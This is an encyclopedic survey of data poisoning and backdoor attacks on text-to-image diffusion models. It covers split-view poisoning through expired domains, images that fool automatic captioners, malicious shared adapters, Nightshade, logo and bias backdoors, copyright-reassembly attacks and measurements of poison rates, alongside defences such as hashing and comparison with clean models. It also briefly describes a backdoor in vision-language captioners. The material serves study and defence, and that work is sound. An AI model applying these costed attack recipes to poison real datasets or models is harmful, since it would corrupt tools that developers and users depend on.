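# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on the training of generative image models

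## How image generators are trained and where tampering can enter

Data poisoning and backdoor attacks tamper with a machine-learning model through the materials used to build it. They can make a text-to-image generator, a program that turns a written prompt into a picture, add a company's logo that nobody asked for, draw the wrong object for a common word, or produce an image the attacker chose whenever a certain character appears in the prompt. Few developers produce all the materials for a generator themselves. They collect pictures from the web, use other models to write the captions, start from weights that a stranger published, and tune the result on people's ratings. Each of these materials gives outsiders a chance to change what the finished model draws.

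### How a diffusion model learns to draw

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, and its training begins by spoiling good pictures. The training program takes an image x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here t is the step number, and ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t grows, on a schedule the developer fixes in advance. When ᾱₜ is 0.64, the mixture contains the picture at strength 0.8 and the noise at strength 0.6. When ᾱₜ is close to 0, almost none of the picture remains.

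The denoiser, a neural network, receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts ε, the noise that was added. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the real and predicted noise. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean picture, because xₜ and ε determine x₀ through the formula above. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), the source of this training method, reports that predicting the clean picture directly gave worse images in early experiments. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats until a picture is left.

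A network called a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the denoiser. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the research in this field, typically takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes the denoiser as receiving the encoded prompt at every step, along with the noisy image and the step number. Cross-attention layers, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced for this purpose, combine the prompt with the image. They score how well each region of the unfinished image matches each part of the prompt, and each region takes the most information from the parts that score highest. The same paper moved the denoising process from pixels to a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

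Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux learn a straight path between a picture x₀ and noise ε, which *ConceptAttention* (2025) writes as zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. According to *Elastic Diffusion Transformer* (2026), this lets them generate good pictures in far fewer steps. They also replace the U-Net, the older type of denoiser, with a transformer that processes text and image together. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) scaled this design to 8 billion parameters.

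Both older and newer models share a weakness that follows from the training objective. The objective compares the model's prediction with the correct output for one captioned picture. It has no term for whether the caption describes the picture or whether the picture has been tampered with. A denoiser trained on enough pictures of cats captioned "dog" learns to draw cats for "dog", the same way it learns everything else.

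### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing altered or chosen examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a drinks company might post café photographs across the web that show its red cup on every table, hoping that generators will learn to draw the cup in every café. The cup is the target of this attack, but a target can also be an image, a style or a bias. The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 50 such photographs in a set of 10,000 make a rate of 0.5%.

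A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Triggers can be words, characters or noise patterns. For example, a model with a backdoor might draw cafés normally and add a red cup only when the prompt contains one rare accented letter. The term also has a harmless use on sites where people share image models, where many add-on files come with a "trigger word" that calls up the character or style they were made for.

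Poisoning is an attack method and a backdoor is a result, and each can occur without the other. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned images that cause a model to draw a logo without a trigger. Conversely, a person who edits a model's weights directly can plant a backdoor without changing any dataset.

Poisoned examples also differ in whether a person checking them would notice a mismatch. In dirty-label poison, the caption visibly mismatches the image, as when a photograph of a cat is captioned "a dog". *Nightshade* (2023) used mismatched pairs like this as its simplest attack. In clean-label poison, the caption looks correct, as when the café photograph with the red cup is captioned "a cup of coffee on a café table". According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), attackers moved towards clean labels because mismatched examples are more likely to be detected and filtered out.

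Tampering with a model is different from manipulating it through a prompt. A user who words a request to get an untampered model's output past its safety checker changes only the input. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, classes this as a jailbreak and treats backdoors separately, as the product of poisoned datasets or tampered third-party models. A tampered model can produce unsafe images even when the user has no harmful intent. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* studies modified models that do this for prompts as harmless as "a photo of a cat". Someone who sees a suspicious picture can run the same prompt, with the same starting noise, on a copy of the original model. If the original also produces a suspicious picture, the prompt is the more likely cause. A difference between the two pictures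 suggests that the weights were changed, but not necessarily through tampering, since honest fine-tuning also changes pictures.

### From classifiers to generators

Backdoors in neural networks began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University presented BadNets, which included a traffic-sign classifier that recognised ordinary stop signs but classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model or downloads a finished one, as most users of open image generators still do.

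Around 2020, researchers extended backdoor attacks from classifiers to generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the time, in which one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Backdoors in generators are harder to defend against because a generator can return any image, so the defender does not know what to look for, whereas a classifier with a backdoor can only return a wrong label from a known list.

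Attacks on diffusion models followed in late 2022 and 2023. Some of the first put the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2023) instead put a backdoor in the text encoder that a single unusual character could trigger, and *Nightshade* (2023) targeted scraped pictures. Since 2025, work has extended to components and data outside the denoiser: captioning models, add-on files that hobbyists trade, databases that some generators retrieve from, and ratings that developers use for final tuning.

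### The points of entry

Wei and colleagues sort attackers by what they can see. A black-box attacker sees only finished images, a gray-box attacker also sees the intermediate result of each denoising step, and a white-box attacker has the weights and the code. Write access matters more for tampering with training, and the requirements are often modest.

| Entry point | Who could tamper | What that person needs |
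|---|---|---|
| Scraped image-caption pairs | The owner of a web address on the dataset's list | Control over what the address serves |
| Automatic captions | Anyone whose pictures a scraper collects, or the supplier of the captioning model | Altered pictures online, or control of the captioner |
| Fine-tuning sets | The publisher of a small dataset, or a contributor to one | The ability to add examples |
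| Downloaded models and adapters | Anyone who uploads a file | A copy of the weights, a computer to train on and an account |
| Retrieval databases | Someone who supplies images or search components | Write access to the database and, in the published attack, control of the search model |
| Preference ratings | Raters, users whose choices count, publishers of rating sets | The ability to submit or publish ratings |

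### Scraped image-caption pairs

Web-scale datasets are often published as lists of links to images. LAION-5B, one of the largest open collections for training image generators, consists of five billion web addresses, each with a caption, and users have to download the images from the original sites. Storage costs, privacy and copyright keep publishers from distributing the images directly. Most earlier research had assumed that an attacker could get poisoned data into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could do so by exploiting this arrangement.

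The list stores each caption but only the web address of the picture, so the picture can change after the list is published. If the owner of a domain name stops paying to renew it, anyone may take it over and decide what every address under it serves. People who downloaded the dataset earlier have the old pictures, while everyone who downloads it later receives the new ones under the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker needs no inside knowledge, because the list is public, and doesn't have to guess when a developer will start downloading.

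Working from two data centres, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar offered it for sale. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 41,000 of the 408 million in LAION-400M. A budget of $1,000 would have bought a larger share. The paper's text puts that share at 0.02% to 0.79%, while its table, which includes three datasets released later, lists minimum shares between 0.01% and 0.61%. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day of its release in August 2022, because domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting addresses.

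An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download images from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six such domains for each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged the traffic. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset and at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. By this strict count, more than 800 downloads in six months could have been poisoned.

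They also tested whether an attacker could poison a model by changing only the images, not the captions. They replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. The model gave a particular image the attacker's chosen label in 60% of attempts, and in a second experiment it classified a particular image as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts. This is strong evidence that poisoned data can reach a model through a scraped dataset, but weaker evidence about image generators, because CLIP matches images to text rather than generating them.

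The researchers proposed using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the image file that changes if even one byte changes. The publisher lists the fingerprint next to the address, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B, added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also built the check into img2dataset, the downloading tool behind roughly three quarters of the traffic they saw. Switching on the check when downloading one of these datasets blocks this attack, but it also discards images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M (CC-3M), 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original fingerprints. Most of the other images still online had probably just been resized or saved again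 by their owners. More tolerant fingerprints would keep these images, but an attacker can fool such fingerprints.

Since then, some projects have archived their images, while others still download them from links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives its images, partly because others can change what an open web link leads to. *Theia* (2026) starts from Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs that is still distributed as a file of labels and web addresses. Its downloader gathers 100,000 intact images and replaces each dead link with another address from the remaining 1.7 million. It guards against broken files and error pages served as images, but a check for completeness would not catch an intact image substituted by a new owner of the domain.

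Carlini and colleagues studied a second route, for datasets that take periodic snapshots of pages anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes its copies on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to enter the permanent copy before a moderator removes it from the live page. They estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could be poisoned this way, but said that blocks and editing limits would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. The route matters more for language models than for image generators, though some image lists include pictures from Wikipedia.

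### Captions, fine-tuning sets and downloaded files

Many developers no longer trust the text found next to a picture, so they have a vision-language model, which takes in images and writes about them, generate a new caption. This corrects careless captions, but it makes the caption depend on how the model interprets the image. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to an image can make the model describe something else. The attack succeeded in over 73% of cases against commercial services from Google and Microsoft, without access to their internals. An attacker can post such an image without any access to the developer's systems, and the developer's own pipeline then writes the wrong caption. Wu and colleagues found defences that work, but also found that attackers can adapt to them.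 They expect this contest to lower the quality of training data and raise the cost of developing models.

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of images, often to teach it a style or a subject. The smaller set helps an attacker because a few poisoned images make up a larger share of it. Ten images are 1% of a set of 1,000, but about 0.0000025% of LAION-400M. Fine-tuning sets often come from strangers who publish them for free, and anyone who can contribute to a shared collection can get poisoned images to everyone who trains on it.

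Users give up the most control when they download a finished model, because the uploader had complete access to its weights. Today people usually share adapters, or LoRAs, which are small files of extra weights that change the behaviour of a larger model. An adapter contains pairs of thin tables, and the product of each pair is added to a layer's table of weights. For a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table have 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million, which is why adapters take up only about 2 to 200 megabytes. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 868,069 adapters trained in a month on Civitai, one of the largest sharing sites.

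Users of these sites choose files by preview pictures, descriptions and download numbers, and have no practical way to inspect what they load. According to Chen and colleagues, the platforms moderate the visible parts of an upload and may look for copies of popular files, but lack tools to scan the weights for malicious functions. Users then merge several adapters and upload the result as a new file, so a tampered adapter can spread under an innocent uploader's name. Even a careful user can therefore learn little about where the weights came from by checking the last uploader's reputation.

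### Retrieval databases and preference ratings

Some generators look up related images in a database while generating an image, which lets a smaller model produce better pictures. Fang, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, attacked such a system by adding a tiny share of images to the database and substituting a tampered search model that retrieves them when a trigger appears in the prompt. The attacker needs considerable access, since they have to reach both the database and the search model. Still, adopters need to check both as well as the generator, because a clean generator can still produce the attacker's picture if its search model and database have been tampered with.

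The last place tampering can enter is the human ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes the recent spread of RLHF from language models to diffusion models. Each preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score outputs as people would, and the generator then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Somebody who supplies false or carefully chosen ratings can therefore influence the generator without changing any of its training captions.

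### Incidents outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found that one domain hosting more than ten images had changed both owner and content. A speculator had bought it and was using it to serve advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images, nearly half, no longer closely matched their first versions by August 2022. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. This is reassuring about those two datasets up to 2022, but it also indicates how hard such a search is, because ordinary changes on the web would hide many deliberate ones.

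Researchers at the University of Chicago publicly released *Nightshade* as a tool for artists who want to make their work harmful to models that train on it without permission. A treated picture can help poison a model only if a scraper collects it, the developer's filters let it through, and enough other treated pictures enter the same training set.

The evidence above for tampering with automatic captions, fine-tuning sets, retrieval databases and preference ratings comes from experiments, some of them close to real conditions. Wu and colleagues attacked commercial captioning services. Chen and colleagues tested their poisoned adapters on Civitai and its Chinese counterpart Liblib, neither of which detected them, and have since reported the weakness to both platforms.

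On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer (2026), in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, reported a malicious copy of an OpenAI release on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The copy imitated the original's name and description and had reached the site's trending list with more than 200,000 downloads, a number that HiddenLayer at first judged to be probably inflated. It included a program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The original was not an image generator, and the harm came from this program rather than from altered weights. The incident confirms that attackers can get a false model in front of many users by copying a trusted name. A scan for malicious code can catch a program like this one, but it cannot catch a backdoor in an image model, because the backdoor consists only of numbers in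 the weight file.

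## Poisoned images and captions: what the published attacks do

Some attackers can place images or captions in a training set but cannot change the training code or the finished weights, so they rely on the developer to train the model in the normal way. Published attacks of this kind have aimed to make a common word produce the wrong object, add a logo to unrelated pictures, attach a bias to everyday phrases, or get a model to reproduce a copyrighted picture.

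### Adding mislabelled images

Most early attacks on diffusion models changed the training objective or the image generation process as well as the data. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisoning the data alone would work. Following BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, they added the same visual pattern to images from several categories, gave them all the caption of one other category, and mixed them into the training set. They then trained the models as usual.

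In one test, researchers trained Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten categories, with a poison rate of 10%. The poisoned images showed other objects with the pattern added, and had the caption "A photo of a garbage truck". When that caption was used as a prompt, 54% of the generated pictures showed something else and contained the pattern. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, although none of the real garbage trucks in the training set had it, and 26.1% were normal. The model had learned to associate the caption with both the other objects and the pattern, and it could add the pattern without replacing the garbage truck.

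Altogether, the pattern appeared in 73.4% of the generated pictures. With ten categories of similar size, a 10% poison rate means that roughly half the training images captioned "garbage truck" contained the pattern, so it was more common in the model's output than in those training images. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification, although here the trigger is the words "garbage truck" rather than the pattern. They found the same effect when the poisoned images were correctly captioned, and with BadT2I, an earlier attack that also altered the training objective.

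The visible symptoms depend on the poison rate. At 1%, most pictures with the pattern still showed the right object. From about 5% upwards, wrong objects became the main symptom. Prompts for other categories gave pictures of normal quality at every rate, so a developer who checks only average quality would miss the attack.

Amplification also helps defenders, because the model's generated pictures contain more evidence of poisoning than the training set does. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors on both, and every detector did better on the generated pictures, though the gains varied widely. One detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.561 to 0.766 in one comparison, while a different detector's rose by only 0.001 in another. They also found that poisoning duplicated images made the model copy its training pictures more closely and ignore the prompt more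 often, which is another reason for developers to remove duplicates.

These experiments used 10 to 15 categories and, for Stable Diffusion, captions with identical wording. Web-scale datasets have thousands of concepts and far more varied captions, so the percentages are a poor guide to results at that scale.

### Nightshade: corrupting one concept

*Nightshade*, from the University of Chicago, found that a few hundred poisoned images can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions, because even a huge dataset has few images of most individual concepts. In LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images. In a set of one million images, such a concept would have fewer than 400 clean images, so an attacker could match them with fewer than 400 poisoned ones, less than 0.04% of the whole set.

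Between 500 and 1,000 mislabelled images, such as pictures of cats captioned "dog", were enough to corrupt a concept. Nightshade is a later, clean-label version of this attack. A Nightshade image looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, but small changes to its pixels make an encoder place it close to cats in feature space.

This is possible because an encoder can respond strongly to changes that a person can't see. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about three million colour values, which the encoder compresses into a much shorter list of numbers. If each colour value changes slightly and every change pushes those numbers in the same direction, the total shift can be large. The denoiser learns from the compressed version, so it receives something that resembles a cat, together with the word "dog".

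Nightshade also gives its poisoned images very similar cat features, so that their effects on the model's weights add up instead of partly cancelling out, as they do with ordinary mislabelled cat photos that differ in pose, colour and background. With this method, fewer than 100 images could corrupt a prompt in SDXL, the 2023 version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers started from a finished SDXL and trained it further, which is closer to updating a model than to training one from scratch. A user who asks the poisoned model for a dog gets a distorted animal or, with enough poisoned images, a cat.

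The damage spreads to related concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts for dragons. A text encoder places related words close together in feature space, so training that changes the model's response to one word also changes its response to nearby words. A user therefore can't reliably avoid the poison by choosing a synonym. Several attacks can also affect the same prompt. When the researchers poisoned enough separate concepts, the model lost much of its general ability to generate images.

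This spread makes an attack harder to hide. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) found that poisoning a model to generate unsafe images also affected prompts the attacker had not chosen, and identified similarity between concepts as a cause. A developer who finds one corrupted word should therefore test closely related words to see how far the damage extends and to find the word the attacker targeted.

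The SDXL result is now three years old. Wu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, wrote in 2025 that an attacker needs to know the target model's feature space to compute effective clean-label poison, and that poison made for one model is likely to have little effect on others. An artist who treats a picture today can't know which encoder a future developer will use. The figure of fewer than 100 images is therefore best read as Nightshade's result against a model the poison was prepared for, not as a forecast for current generators.

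### Glaze and the dispute over protective poisoning

The Chicago laboratory had already released Glaze, a tool for artists who fear imitation. People often fine-tune a generator on a few dozen pictures by one artist to produce new pictures in that artist's style. Glaze makes small changes to the artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns a different style. It is meant to protect the artist who uses it, not to damage the model's other abilities. Nightshade is meant to penalize whoever scrapes the picture, by damaging a concept that every user of the model may need.

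The case for these tools is partly that the alternatives are weak. Artists can ask scrapers not to take their work, and some companies accept requests to exclude particular images, but a scraper can ignore a request and the artist may never find out. The Nightshade paper proposed the tool as a last defence against developers who ignore such requests. Its stated goal was to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying for licences becomes the better choice, and not to destroy models. On this view, developers can easily avoid the harm by asking permission and getting an untreated copy.

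The last argument applies better to large companies than to everyone else. A student or hobbyist who downloads a public dataset did not choose which sites the collector scraped, but the poison affects them just as it affects the collector. The method also works the same way whatever the motive, so a company could use it to sabotage a rival's model. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on risks for industry and authorities, cites the Chicago work as an example of how attackers can make poisoning inconspicuous.

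Another objection is that a picture keeps the protection it had when the artist posted it, while methods for removing that protection keep improving. According to Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack. Those changes can't protect copies of older pictures that scrapers already have. An artist who trusts the tool too much may also post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

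The project has continued despite the disagreement. In late 2026 its home page still offered Glaze 2.2 for download and linked to Nightshade. The page also noted that *MIT Technology Review* had named the lead developer, Shawn Shan, its innovator of the year for 2024. Security researchers still class Nightshade as a poisoning attack, as *The Alignment Illusion* does. Artists can use the tools to hinder scrapers, though without a guarantee of protection, and for a developer a treated picture is poisoned data whatever the reason for treating it.

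### Fooling the captioner

Automatic captions remove much of the ordinary dirty-label poison, which pairs images with false captions. If someone posts a cat with the caption "dog", the captioning model writes "cat". Wu and colleagues studied altered images that cause the captioning model itself to write the false caption. If it describes a statue as a cat, the generator learns to draw statues for the word "cat".

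| Poisoned image | If the developer keeps the original caption | If the developer generates a new caption |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | The model learns from the wrong caption | The captioner usually corrects the caption |
| Nightshade image | The caption is right, but the altered features remain | The caption is right, but the altered features remain |
| Image altered to fool the captioner | Little harm if the original caption is accurate | The model learns from the wrong caption |

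Wu and colleagues examined the documentation of 13 popular generators. For three of them, it contained nothing useful about the training data or captions. Among the others, every model since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used automatic captions, and all but those from OpenAI and Google used a publicly available captioner. An attacker can download a public captioner and prepare images against it directly, and many developers may use the same one.

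The researchers attacked three open captioners. On average, 72% of the altered images from one dataset and 91% from another received a caption that named the false object and left out the real one. Changing the captioner's instructions had little effect. The researchers then fine-tuned generators on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 poisoned images for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for a poisoned concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw it in 95% of cases, SDXL in 94% and FLUX in 99%, compared with about 9% for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1.

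Those failure rates were measured with poison making up a quarter of the fine-tuning set, and the researchers used only images that had already fooled the captioner. They also counted as a failure any picture that a classifier did not recognise as the requested concept, whether or not it showed the attacker's target, though the pictures often did show it. A single model trained from scratch, Stable Diffusion 1.5, failed in 97% of cases with a poison rate of about 2.5%.

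The FLUX result is the most useful for current systems because FLUX has the newer transformer design, which gave no protection. Plain mislabelled pairs worked just as well against FLUX, producing a model failure rate of 100%, because any generator that learns from captions will also learn from wrong ones.

An attacker might also tamper with the captioner itself. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor in vision-language models that lets the attacker choose the caption by adding a barely visible trigger to an image. The attacker can choose captions that were not part of the poisoning, without retraining the model. A developer using such a captioner could get false captions for images with the trigger and accurate ones for the rest, so a spot check of ordinary images would not reveal the problem.

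### Logos without a trigger

The attacks above make a model draw the wrong thing, which users tend to notice. *Silent Branding Attack* makes the model draw the requested object with a logo added to it. The poisoned training data consists of attractive pictures with a logo blended into an object, such as a bag or a wall, and captions that don't mention the logo.

The attack works because the captions don't mention the logo. If a caption said "a backpack with a red logo", the model could connect the logo with that phrase. When the logo recurs across many pictures and no caption mentions it, the model learns that pictures in general contain it. The researchers first demonstrated this by fine-tuning SDXL on pictures of a toy in different places and styles, with captions that didn't describe the toy. The toy then appeared in pictures generated for prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene".

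The main tests used logos that SDXL could not already draw. The two datasets were a collection of high-quality Midjourney pictures and a small set of tarot cards for teaching a style. The researchers generated 100 pictures from varied prompts and counted how many contained the logo.

| Model | Trained on Midjourney pictures | Trained on tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.63% | 44.88% |
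| SDXL | 45.00% | 39.68% |
| FLUX | 23.88% | 33.88% |

The SDXL figures match the results for training sets in which every image contained the logo, so the table shows close to the worst case. Lower poison rates gave lower figures. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because the models differ in design and image resolution. The results show that the attack works on both older and newer designs. Because the attack relies on a visible logo and not on changes aimed at one encoder, the attacker does not need to know which model a user will train.

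A user of the poisoned model sees a good picture that follows the prompt, but with a brand's logo on the backpack. A standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts barely changed, from 0.314 to 0.313. People who reviewed 25 poisoned and 25 original training images rejected few of the poisoned ones, though they easily spotted logos that the researchers had simply pasted in. A logo on one bag is unremarkable, so the pattern is easier to find by looking at many images together and noticing the same logo in hundreds of scenes.

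When the researchers trained a second model on pictures from the poisoned one, it also produced the logo. Someone who builds a dataset from generated pictures can therefore end up with poisoned data without downloading the original set.

### Bias attached to ordinary words

Many people could notice a logo that appears everywhere. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) limits the effect to prompts that contain two ordinary words. In one example, a prompt with both "president" and "writing" produces a bald president in a red tie. The image matches the prompt, which doesn't mention hair or clothes.

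The poisoned images show the chosen feature, and their captions contain both trigger words but don't mention the feature. Clean examples with only one of the words train the model to produce the feature only when both appear. Each attack used 400 poisoned images, which the researchers estimated would cost $12 to $18 to make. The poisoned pairs also passed the filter used for LAION-400M to remove captions that don't match their images.

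With one fixed prompt per attack, an average of about 94% of pictures showed the implanted feature. The more realistic test used 300 varied prompts per attack and 20 pictures per prompt, and also measured how often a clean model produced the same feature by chance. The first three rows below are for SDXL and the others are for Stable Diffusion 2.

| Words in the prompt | Implanted feature | Clean model | Poisoned model |
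|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald president in a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as four to eight times, but the range in the table is wider. The share of old people rose only about 1.6 times, because the clean model already drew them often. A model that draws old people in 44% of such pictures may have learned that from ordinary data, and anyone investigating a suspected bias can distinguish this from poisoning only by comparing the model with a clean version.

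The backdoor also partly works when a prompt contains only one of its two trigger words. With just "professor" or just "cinematic" in the prompt, the poisoned model drew a female professor in 48.8% of pictures on average, against about 15% for the clean model. A defender could therefore look for the backdoor by testing single words for large differences from a clean model. Testing every pair of words is impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. In some of the attacks, however, single words had only a small effect.

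The attack depends on captions that omit the feature. A developer could probably weaken the attack by replacing them with detailed automatic captions, because if a caption mentions the red tie, the model can connect the tie with those words.

### Reassembling a copyrighted picture

In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who owns the copyright to a picture and wants a model to reproduce it, as evidence for a lawsuit. Their attack, SilentBadDiffusion, divides the picture into about five elements and places each one in a new, otherwise unrelated training image, with a caption that accurately describes the element. The attacker does not add the picture itself to the training set, and no single added image resembles it closely enough for a copy detector to flag.

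The model learns each element together with its description. A prompt that lists all the descriptions is the trigger, and it makes the model put the elements back together. Other prompts produce normal pictures, so ordinary users would probably never see the copyrighted one. The attacker can reuse the trigger prompt until a picture is close enough to the copyrighted one.

Wang and colleagues counted a picture as a copy if an automatic copy detector scored it above 0.5. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found copies in 17% to 48% of triggered pictures when the poison rate was 5% to 10% and the target was a Midjourney picture. In a more realistic test, with an average of 118 poisoned images among 60,000 clean ones, the share fell to 1.13%. That rate may be enough for this attack, though it would be poor for most others, because a claimant can generate hundreds of pictures and needs only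 a few copies. The experiment doesn't show whether a court would accept a high detector score as infringement or overlook the claimant's own part in causing it.

The title's claim that stronger models are easier to attack has limited support. When the target was a Pokémon picture, the share of copies rose from 8.57% in Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 32.85% in version 1.4, then fell slightly in version 1.5. The explanation is plausible, since a model that combines several described objects well should also reassemble the pieces well. But these five versions are closely related and date from 2022, so the trend is weak evidence about the much larger models that followed.

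The attack also requires suitable captions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could buy expired web addresses and change both the images and their captions. But in datasets such as LAION-400M, the published list fixes the captions, so Carlini and colleagues had to search for addresses whose existing captions suited their purpose. Finding captions that describe the exact elements of one picture would be harder. An attacker who publishes a complete fine-tuning set does not have this problem.

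### Clean-label backdoors in 2026

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) claims the first clean-label backdoor attack on text-to-image models. It reports that the attack has a high success rate, leaves the model's behaviour on other prompts normal, and evades mainstream defences, including commercial content filters. Whether the attack is the first depends on the definition of "clean-label", because the attacks by Naseh and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also pair images with captions that fit them.

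## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

The attacks described so far used anything from fewer than 100 poisoned images to a training set in which every picture contained a logo. To judge whether an amount matters, a developer has to know which measure the researchers used. The count is the number of poisoned examples. The poison rate is their share of the whole training set, and the concept share is their share of the examples that teach the same concept, such as every image with "dragon" in its caption.

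### A tiny share of the data can be a large share of a concept

According to *Nightshade*, "alien" appears in 0.0087% of the 600 million captions in LAION-Aesthetic, or about 52,000 captions, and "night" appears in 0.22%, or about 1.3 million. Adding 5,000 poisoned images for one of these words would increase the number of images captioned with it by about 10% for "alien" but only 0.4% for "night".

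| | "alien" | "night" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images with the word | 52,200 | 1,320,000 |
| Poisoned images | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Poison rate | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |
| Concept share | 8.7% | 0.38% |

A developer inspecting images at random would have to look at about 120,000 to expect to find one poisoned image. Among the images captioned "alien", about one in eleven would be poisoned.

A concept's vulnerability to poisoning also depends on how many clean images have captions with related words. "Neon" appears in 0.024% of the captions, but "neon" and words close to it in feature space appear in 0.93%. The Nightshade researchers found that this wider count predicted a concept's vulnerability better than the count for the word alone. In a model they trained from scratch on a million images, the number of Nightshade images needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean images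 related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of that number. As with the SDXL result, 2% isn't a safety limit for other models.

Developers should calculate the share of poisoned images within the data for the current training run, because clean data from an earlier run gives limited protection. Finished models in the same study had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean images, yet 750 mislabelled images in an update of 100,000 were usually enough to corrupt a concept.

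### Unsafe images and the proportion of the training set

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of unsafe material, such as images of violence, nudity and weapons, affects a whole model. Nobody had planted these images as poison, but the experiment is unusually informative because the researchers trained the same generator repeatedly and changed only the data.

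The generator had 1.2 billion parameters and used the newer transformer design. Most of its training images were synthetic, made by FLUX and Midjourney. A safety classifier flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images as unsafe. The researchers made seven training sets by removing or duplicating the flagged images, or by drawing smaller samples. They trained a model on each set, and the same classifier judged 10,000 images generated by each model.

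| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, including duplicates | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

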